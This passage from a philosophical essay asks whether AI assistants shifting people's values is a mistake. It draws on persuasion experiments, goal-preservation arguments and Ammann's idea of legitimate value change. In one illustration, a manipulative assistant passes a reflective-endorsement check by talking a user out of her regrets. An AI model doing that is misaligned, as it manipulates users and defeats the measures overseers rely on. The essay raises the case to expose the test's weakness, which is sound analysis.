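| Experiment | What changed | Last measurement |
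|---|---|---|
| Williams-Ceci and colleagues | opinions on policy | soon after writing |
| Hewitt and colleagues | opinions on policy | just after one conversation |
| Cheng and colleagues | views of one's own conduct | just after one conversation |
| Teng and colleagues | ratings of particular acts | two weeks later |
| Rahman and colleagues | balance of values | one task later |

The experiment by Rahman and colleagues can't show that a year of evening conversations would leave her values unchanged. Suppose each conversation shifts her by 0.4 points and 99 per cent of the shift fades before the next evening. If the remainders add up, she moves by about 1.5 points in a year, which is a large change on a six-point scale. But the evening after a single conversation, she would be only 0.004 points from where she would be if the shift had faded completely. Given how much scores varied between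 people, an experiment of this kind would need hundreds of thousands of participants to detect that difference.

The remainders might not add up, because conversations about different things could push her in different directions, and her sister might push back. Only a long trial could settle this, and no finished trial of the right kind seems to exist. Oxford Internet Institute's *The Social Effects of AI Interaction* describes a randomised trial lasting several months, due to end in December 2026, but it studies how people see and treat each other, not what they value. *Does AI Use Make People More Conservative or More Progressive?* proposes giving several hundred people a chatbot for six months and comparing their political attitudes with those of a control group that doesn't get one. One group's chatbot would be instructed to present several perspectives. The proposal has no results yet,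 and it acknowledges that people in the control group may use other AI systems.

Because there have been no long trials, both alarming and reassuring answers remain possible. The long-running surveys of value change offer little help because they did not involve AI.

### Which agent do the participants resemble?

Most people who used the biased writing tool seem to resemble Everitt and colleagues' ignorant agent, which plans as though nothing will change how it makes decisions. They thought the tool was balanced and denied that it had affected them, so they had no reason to stop using it. The realistic agent would have foreseen the shift and accounted for it.

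The comparison with the ignorant agent is imperfect, because the agent makes its mistake when it plans, whereas the researchers assigned people the tool and measured what they noticed afterwards. But someone who fails to notice a change after it happens is unlikely to have predicted it.

Teng and colleagues also conclude that their participants were unaware of the influence, because the participants rated the persuasive and neutral chatbots as equally likeable and convincing. These ratings are weak evidence, since a person can find a chat about cats and an argument about nepotism equally convincing and still notice that only the argument was meant to change her mind.

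The people whom the Cornell researchers warned are harder to classify. Hearing in advance that the tool was biased gave them some of the foresight that the ignorant agent lacks, yet they shifted as much as the others. Perhaps they thought the warning applied only to more gullible people, in which case they still resemble the ignorant agent. Or perhaps they believed it applied to them but could not correct for the bias while writing. None of the three agents has that problem, because each changes only through its own actions and can avoid any bad change it foresees.

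People sometimes notice that AI has influenced them. In the experiment by Hewitt and colleagues, 44 per cent said that the conversation had changed their views. Influence may be easier to notice when a chatbot openly discusses a subject than when it finishes your sentences. People who noticed the change might happily talk to the chatbot again. A realistic agent might too, because it protects its goals but accepts better beliefs, and a conversation about tax reform may supply some.

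The people who preferred a flattering chatbot look more like the hedonistic agent, which adopts whatever goal it will find easiest to satisfy. They trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. But that agent changes its standard, whereas these people probably still wanted to be in the right and had found a source that told them they were. That is closer to tampering with the meter that records one's progress. They also need not have foreseen any change in themselves, since hearing that you were right is pleasant whether or not it affects you later.

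Naaman may be the clearest example of a realistic agent. He told Science News that he turns to AI for help only after writing down his own thoughts. He expects the tool to influence him and arranges his work so that he can tell which ideas were his. The liberals and conservatives who resisted a chatbot in the experiment by Wise and colleagues are a less clear example. They rejected an argument they disliked, which people can do without thinking about how they might change.

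To find out which agent people resemble, researchers would have to tell them how a chatbot is likely to change them and let them refuse. They could offer people a choice between a neutral chatbot and a persuasive one like the one in Hong Kong, tell them how far and in which direction the persuasive one usually moves people, and ask for their reasons. Someone who refused the persuasive chatbot because she thought her present ratings were correct would resemble the realistic agent. Someone who accepted it because she would be content with her new ratings would resemble the hedonistic agent. Someone who believed the forecast applied to everyone but herself would resemble the ignorant agent.

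Nobody seems to have run this experiment, and it would be hard to run for the values that matter most to people. The researchers in Hong Kong picked acts that an earlier group had rated near the middle of the scale, so that opinions could shift in either direction. An ethics committee might approve a chatbot that tries to change what people think of a footballer who passes only to his friends, but probably not one that tries to make parents care less about their children.

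## Is a person who lets their values change making a mistake?

If researchers offered people a choice of chatbots and many knowingly accepted the one that would change their values, we would still have to decide whether those people had made a mistake. Omohundro and Bostrom's argument suggests that they had, because someone who gives up a goal makes herself less likely to achieve it. Some philosophers now dispute that giving up a goal is irrational. Even a change that involves no irrationality can be bad, for example if a cult causes it.

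### The timing problem

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, accept that keeping a goal usually helps an agent achieve it, but deny that dropping the goal is irrational. They distinguish *means-rationality* (adopting suitable means to one's ends) from *ends-rationality* (choosing one's ends for reasons). The usual argument for goal preservation relies only on means-rationality, because Omohundro and Bostrom want it to hold for any agent, whatever its goals.

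The reasoning against it goes roughly like this:

1. An agent is means-irrational only if it fails to take a required means to a goal it has.
2. Until it drops a goal, it can take every means that the goal requires.
3. Once it has dropped the goal, it no longer needs to take any means to it.
4. So there is no time at which it fails to take a required means to a goal it has.

Marian, for example, wants to paint a wall blue, which will take her two days. She knows she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day. She paints all day and doesn't press the button. The next day she no longer has the goal, so she leaves the wall half finished. She worked towards the goal for as long as she had it.

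The first premise fits the usual definition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013), people are instrumentally rational insofar as they adopt suitable means to their ends. Suppose a man intends to catch the eight o'clock train, knows he has to leave now, and stays in his chair. He is irrational as long as he still intends to catch it. He can fix this by leaving or by giving up on the train, and giving up isn't a further mistake. Raz, in *Instrumental Rationality*, goes further and argues that having a goal does not in itself give a person a reason. If so, Marian's goal gives her no reason to paint the wall, let alone to keep wanting to.

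### When does Marian go wrong?

A critic on LessWrong replies that Marian makes her mistake on the first day, when she decides not to press the button. At that moment she still wants the wall to be blue and knows it won't be unless she presses, so she is declining a necessary means to her own goal.

Southan and his co-authors anticipated this reply. They agree that it is normally irrational to deprive yourself of means you will need later, as Marian would if she threw away her only brush. But they make an exception when the means is the goal itself. Marian would spend the second day failing at something she wanted if she had no brush, but if she no longer had the goal, she would never fail at anything she wanted at the time.

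The critic answers that people are irrational when they don't take the means necessary to their goal, whether or not they achieve it. A rational painter may fail because it rains, and an irrational one may succeed by luck. So it doesn't matter that Marian no longer wants a blue wall by the time the wall turns out not to be blue.

The critic seems to be right about this case. The man with the train stops being irrational only when he gives up his plan. Marian keeps her plan until the night, so for several hours she has a goal and refuses something she knows it requires. Brunero holds in *The extended theory of instrumental rationality and means-ends coherence* that people can be instrumentally irrational about an intention before they start acting on it, so she can't excuse herself by pointing out that the rest of the painting was due the next day.

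The exception also seems to excuse too much. Suppose a mother wants her daughter to inherit her house, knows that an unsigned will is void, and never signs it. She will be dead by the time her goal fails, so she will never have the goal and see it fail. Yet she has surely made a mistake about means. Defenders could reply that signing was an ordinary means she should have taken while alive, but then it is hard to see why pressing a button isn't one too.

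### Whose goals count?

In another example from the debate, Ronya's goal is to eat cake whenever someone offers it to her. She drops the goal on Monday night, and on Tuesday she declines a friend's offer of cake. One of Southan's readers counts this as a failure. Southan accepts that Ronya fails by "the goal", but not by "her goal", because she no longer had that goal when she declined.

| How Ronya counts failures | If she keeps the goal | If she drops it |
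|---|---|---|
| By the goal she has on Monday | 0 | 1 |
| By the goal she has when the cake arrives | 0 | 0 |

The realistic agent of Everitt and colleagues judges outcomes by the goal it has when it decides. Theorem 16 assumes this standard, so it can't show that judging them by a later goal is irrational. The same is true of other arguments for goal preservation. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, finds that instrumental rationality biases agents towards preserving their desires, even if those desires are picked at random. But he uses decision theory, which normally scores an option by the desires the agent has when choosing. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* sets out a similar argument about machines, but only for an entity "purely fixated" on maximising its present utility function.

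Another reader thought the timing problem merely restated Theorem 14, in which the hedonistic agent gives itself a goal that everything satisfies. Southan disagreed because he doesn't predict that agents will change their goals and doesn't think dropping a goal has to satisfy anything. The table supports him, since keeping the goal and dropping it tie when counted by the later goal. Ronya may therefore do either, whereas the hedonistic agent has a positive reason to switch.

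But the difference disappears with a small change to what is counted. The timing argument counts only failures to take the means to a goal. If Ronya counted disappointments instead, and her friend might run out of cake, she could avoid the risk of disappointment by dropping the goal. She would then have a reason to drop every goal that might fail.

The right way of counting may depend on the goal. A commenter on the LessWrong post *to what degree do we have goals* would press a button to remove a desire for heroin, but not one to remove a desire for peace on earth. The craving matters to this person only while it lasts, like a taste for spinach, whereas peace matters to them whether or not they will go on wanting it. So a person can let a taste go without making a mistake about means. But if she cares about something for its own sake, and knowingly lets that concern lapse when she could easily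 keep it, the critic's objection to Marian applies to her too.

### Reasons for having a goal

The timing argument sets ends-rationality aside because the argument is about an imagined superintelligence that could have any goal. But people sometimes drop a goal because they conclude that it isn't worth having, so we can't set ends-rationality aside for them. Suppose a man has spent ten years planning revenge and comes to think that revenge is worthless. If he judged this thought only by his present goal, he would have to resist it, because dropping the goal would make him less likely to take revenge. Most of us would think better of him for taking the thought seriously.

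Gandhi may refuse the pill because he believes killing is wrong, not because he wants to protect his goals as such. Southan points out that an argument meant for all rational agents can't rely on such a moral reason, because some agents might not recognise it. Our agreement with Gandhi is therefore weaker evidence for goal preservation than it appears, since we might agree with him only because we share his view of killing.

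Southan also mentions well-being. If someone's life gets worse because she stops caring about consistency, for example, she has made a mistake about her own interests, even if she has broken no rule about means and ends. So a person whose values change could be mistaken about the means to her goals, about which goals deserve her effort, or about what is good for her. A theorem about goal preservation can apply only to mistakes about means.

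The woman with the assistant is unlikely to have made that mistake, because she never had a moment like Marian's. One participant in the debate argues that an accidental change of goals isn't irrational, but failing to plan against one is. That criticism would apply to her only if she had grounds to expect the change and could reasonably have prevented it. People generally seem to underestimate how much they will change, so her lack of a plan may have been an ordinary oversight.

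We could instead ask whether she has good reason to care more about hens. That may be the most important question about her year, but she will now answer it with values the conversations helped form. To assess the change without first deciding who is right about hens, we can look at how it came about.

### Three people who come to love jazz

The researcher Nora Ammann calls a change in values *legitimate* if the process behind it meets certain standards. She borrows the word from political philosophy, where a government's legitimacy depends on its procedures. A legitimate change can still leave someone with bad values, just as a legitimate government can pass a bad law. Ammann looks at the process because a change in people's values also changes the standard by which they judge that change.

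Her examples are about people who end up with the same love of jazz.

- Daniel falls asleep at a jazz concert but suspects that he is missing something. He spends weeks listening closely and going to more concerts. At first he struggles to pay attention, but gradually he comes to love the music as his friend does.
- Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz. It uses psychological techniques and mind-altering drugs to make its members love jazz, and they work on her.
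- Finley has no particular view of jazz. A recommender system shows them one video after another about its joys, and a few weeks later they are obsessed.

Daniel and Elsa acquired the same value, so the value itself can't explain why only Elsa's change seems objectionable. Ammann proposes that the difference is *self-determination*, meaning how far the person directed the process and could have slowed, stopped or redirected it. Daniel could have given up at any time. Elsa may have gone to her first meetings freely, but the cult's methods then undermined her ability to leave.

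Finley's case falls between Daniel's and Elsa's. Nobody coerced Finley, but they didn't set out to explore jazz either. The company chose the recommendations largely to make money, and the videos may have been hard to stop watching. The woman with the assistant resembles Finley more than she resembles Daniel or Elsa, though she could argue with her assistant, which Finley could not do with a stream of videos.

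Ammann thinks AI systems risk causing illegitimate value changes, as they arguably did in Finley's case, and preventing legitimate ones like Daniel's.

### Is self-determination enough?

One reader objects that people take on new values whenever they join a new social group. They begin by pretending to hold the group's values, and because others can tell when they are insincere, the values gradually become real. Hardly anyone directs this process, and the reader sees nothing wrong with it. Much of what most people care about would fail a strict test of self-determination. Ammann's test is looser, since she allows that legitimacy may come in degrees and that some changes may be neither legitimate nor illegitimate.

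The same reader considers two simpler rules. Condemning every change that comes from physically altering someone's brain would rule out antidepressants. Permitting any alteration that people choose would seem to cover a patient who chooses an antidepressant and, by bad luck, develops schizophrenia and new values with it. But she consented only to the pill, not to what it did. Consent counts for much less when the person doesn't know what she is consenting to, and nobody knows very precisely what they are consenting to when they use an AI assistant.

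Scott Alexander's Gandhi is a different problem, because he knows what each pill does and chooses to take it. If a limit he set in advance stops a later Gandhi from taking another pill, we could say either that Gandhi is directing his own life or that somebody else is directing it for him. We can't use self-determination to decide which Gandhi ought to be in charge.

Another reader compares some changes to crossing a hanging bridge on which it is dangerous to stop halfway. A person might want to make such a change beforehand and be glad of it afterwards, even though she could not have changed course partway. Ammann concedes that her criterion would sometimes rule out changes that are good from several points of view, such as pressing a button that instantly made everyone peaceful. She accepts this because she thinks abandoning legitimacy could lead to much worse outcomes.

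That argument is persuasive for the button, which somebody would press on behalf of billions of people. It is less persuasive for a traveller who looks at the bridge, knows she can't turn back, and steps onto it. Like Ulysses, she chose to give up control. So it seems better to count control over whether to begin as well as control along the way, provided the person understands what she is beginning.

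A more radical objection is that a person's real values never change. On this view, we want to keep whatever we fundamentally care about, and what Ammann calls value change is only a change in our views about how to achieve it. Some of these fundamental values may be rules about how our other values should develop. If so, goal preservation could apply to the rules while everything else changed, much as it might apply to the fixed "meta-preference" of Boissonnet and colleagues. But the reader who raised this objection admits that people are confused about which of their values are fundamental. People who can't identify their fundamental values will have trouble protecting them.

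### Approval beforehand

We could avoid defining self-determination by asking whether the person approves of the change, but we would then have to decide when to ask her.

Asking her beforehand protects her against the murder pill, but it also protects whatever values she starts with, including prejudices. Someone brought up to despise foreigners may not want to lose that attitude, and an assistant that respected his wishes would have to keep him away from anything that might change it. This is the same lock-in that Carroll and colleagues found when a system serves a person's initial values.

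Approval at each step doesn't reliably protect even the starting values, since Gandhi agreed to every small pill and the pills together still changed his values. Requiring the original person's approval for every later step would prevent this, but it would also mean that whatever a woman cares about at sixty must be something she would have approved of at twenty.

The earlier self may also be unable to judge the change, as Paul argues about transformative experiences. When Daniel found jazz boring, he could approve of listening more carefully, but he couldn't yet approve of loving jazz for the reasons he loves it now.

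### Approval afterwards

*Constructive Alignment* includes a test of approval afterwards, which it calls *reflective endorsement*. Let τ stand for everything that happens to a person while she uses an AI system, and θ_T for her preferences at the end. The test measures how dissatisfied she is with τ when she judges it by θ_T. Her dissatisfaction is high if she thinks that some readily available alternative would have been better. The system may use only policies that keep it within a fixed limit:

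$$D_{\text{refl}}(\tau;\theta_T) < \varepsilon_{\text{refl}}$$

A system can meet this condition by treating the person well, or by giving her preferences that make her satisfied with any treatment. Suppose the limit on dissatisfaction is 2. An honest assistant leaves the woman with a few regrets, so her dissatisfaction is 3 and the assistant fails. A manipulative assistant takes up just as much of her time but passes because it talks her out of regretting anything, which reduces her dissatisfaction to 0.

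Elsa has the same problem. The cult that taught her to love jazz will probably also have taught her to be grateful for the lessons. Filling in a few details that Ammann leaves open, we can compare the three jazz lovers:

| | Daniel | Elsa | Finley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved beforehand? | of exploring jazz | of joining, but not of the methods | nobody asked |
| Approves afterwards? | yes | yes | yes |
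| Could have stopped? | easily | hardly | with some effort |

We can't tell them apart by whether the person approves afterwards, and the more thorough the influence, the less that approval proves. The same problem arises with influences less extreme than a cult. Most people who used the Cornell researchers' biased writing tool were content with its suggestions.

*Constructive Alignment* relies on endorsement and also limits the system's influence. It compares the person's expected preferences under the system with those she would have under some baseline, such as minimal intervention or, in education, a human tutor. The distance between the two, added up over all time steps, must stay within a fixed budget. Suppose the woman ends up 0.1 units from her baseline and stays there for 365 days. That adds up to 36.5 units, the same as a ten-day enthusiasm that takes her 3.65 units away and then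 vanishes. A further limit on the distance at any one time could rule out the enthusiasm while allowing the lasting change.

These limits would restrain a manipulative assistant, but they measure only how much a person changes. Daniel may have changed as much as Elsa did. If a patient AI tutor had helped him to hear what his friend heard, a strict budget would have stopped his lessons at about the point where they began to work. Under another condition, the system must not increase errors in the factual beliefs that shape a person's preferences. This would help Bob, whom a recommender system turned into a conspiracy theorist. It doesn't cover moral disagreement, so the woman could not use it to work out whether she is right about the hens.

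We could make later approval harder to manufacture by first telling the person exactly how the change came about. The philosopher John Christman defends a similar historical test, which depends on whether a person would have resisted the process had she paid attention to it. Finley might be annoyed to learn why the videos kept coming, or might still be glad of them. The test is clearly an improvement, and an assistant's makers could apply part of it by telling users how the system tends to influence people. But a cult can also shape what its members think of its methods. If Elsa learns about the drugs and says she needed them to open her ears, we still have to decide whether to believe her.

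### Approval by an idealised self

If neither the earlier nor the later self is a reliable judge, we might look for a better-informed one. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a powerful AI system should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. The same idea can serve as a test for one person. By this test, a change in the woman's values would be acceptable if a wiser and fully informed version of her would endorse it.

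This test works well for Elsa if we assume her idealised self knows all about the cult and is free of its influence. The person on the hanging bridge could also pass, which is why the reader who came up with that example used idealisation. Ammann replied that a person may have several idealised selves who disagree, and that in practice nobody knows what any of them would say.

Joe Carlsmith develops the worry about disagreement in *On the Limits of Idealized Values* (2021). We could idealise a person by giving her more facts, more time, more empathy or better company, and the results might differ. He doubts that her present attitudes always determine which of these idealised selves has authority over her. If they don't, she can't simply discover her true values by working out what an idealised self would want, and at some point she may have to decide for herself.

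Using this test to judge value change is also circular. The idealised self reaches her conclusions by learning, reflecting and talking to people, and some of her values change along the way. We trust her only if those changes came about properly. If a cult had persuaded her, for example, we would reject her conclusions. So we need some idea of which influences are legitimate before we can describe the idealised self who is meant to identify them.

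For the woman, we would also have to choose whether to idealise the person she was in January or the one she was in December. If both would reach the same view of hens after enough reflection, the choice wouldn't matter, and their agreement would be some evidence that the change in her values was not a mistake. If they would reach different views, the assistant may have influenced the verdict on her values as well as the values themselves.

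### Aspiring to a value

These tests treat the person as someone who gives a verdict at a particular moment. In *Aspiration* (2018), the philosopher Agnes Callard studies people who work towards a value over a long period. A student might take a music appreciation class because she suspects that classical music has something to offer that she can't yet hear. She may have to promise herself chocolate to stay awake through a symphony, because she doesn't yet fully value the music. But she wants more than the chocolate, which she could eat without listening to the symphony.

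Callard calls the student's reasons *proleptic*, meaning that they rest on an incomplete grasp of a good that the student expects to understand better later. The student can't fully justify her efforts by what she cares about now, and she knows this. She treats her present taste as defective and tries to live up to the taste she hopes to acquire. Callard concludes that people can acquire new values rationally. She thinks we misunderstand the process if we look for a single moment of decision.

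This describes Daniel better than any model with fixed goals. The realistic agent would value a love of jazz only for helping it get what it already wants, but Daniel suspects that what he already wants is incomplete. The theory of chosen worldviews comes closer, because it has a person give some weight to how she will later judge her life. However, it requires an exact rating from her later self, and Daniel has only a suspicion.

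A suspicion can mislead. Elsa may have joined the cult because its members seemed to know something she didn't, and a skilled recruiter would encourage that feeling. So we still need Ammann's condition that the person can change course. Daniel kept testing his suspicion by listening, and if the music had never got any better, he could have concluded that his friend was wrong. The cult left Elsa much less chance of finding out that there was nothing to learn.

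For the woman, much depends on how she came to her new values. Perhaps one conversation about eggs left her uneasy, and she went on to read about farming, visit a farm and ask the assistant for the best case against her new view. That would make her more like Daniel. Or perhaps the assistant kept bringing up hens because she responded warmly, and she never looked into the subject anywhere else. She would then be more like Finley, even if she ended up with the same values.

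### Preventing good changes

An assistant could also have stopped her from ever feeling uneasy. Ammann argues that this would be a harm too, because a society that kept people from exploring new values would restrict their freedom to shape their own lives. She draws on John Stuart Mill, who defended liberty partly because people have often been wrong about what is good. Even someone acting on her best current view has reason to protect her ability to revise it.

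Ammann worries most about a mechanism that the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls *value collapse*. It begins when someone replaces a rich value with an explicit measure of it. For example, a university that wants its students to become wise and curious starts to track their grades. People then focus on grades and notice less of what grades leave out, so they are less likely to discover that grades are a poor measure.

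Ammann expects AI systems to strengthen this effect. A person who reads job applications may find an unusual candidate and realise that the firm has been looking for the wrong qualities. An AI system that filters applications by the firm's existing criteria will reject that candidate before anyone reads the application. In another of her examples, George asks an assistant to suggest a new hobby. If it picks the one that best suits his existing values, he may enjoy it but miss a hobby that would have given him something new to care about.

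Unlike a cult, such an assistant would leave George's stated goals as they were, so it would do very well if we judged it by how well it preserved them. Its influence would also be hard to detect, because he would have no new enthusiasm to explain to his friends. Ammann allows that AI systems could help people develop their values, but for now she sees a more imminent danger that they will exploit how easily those values change.
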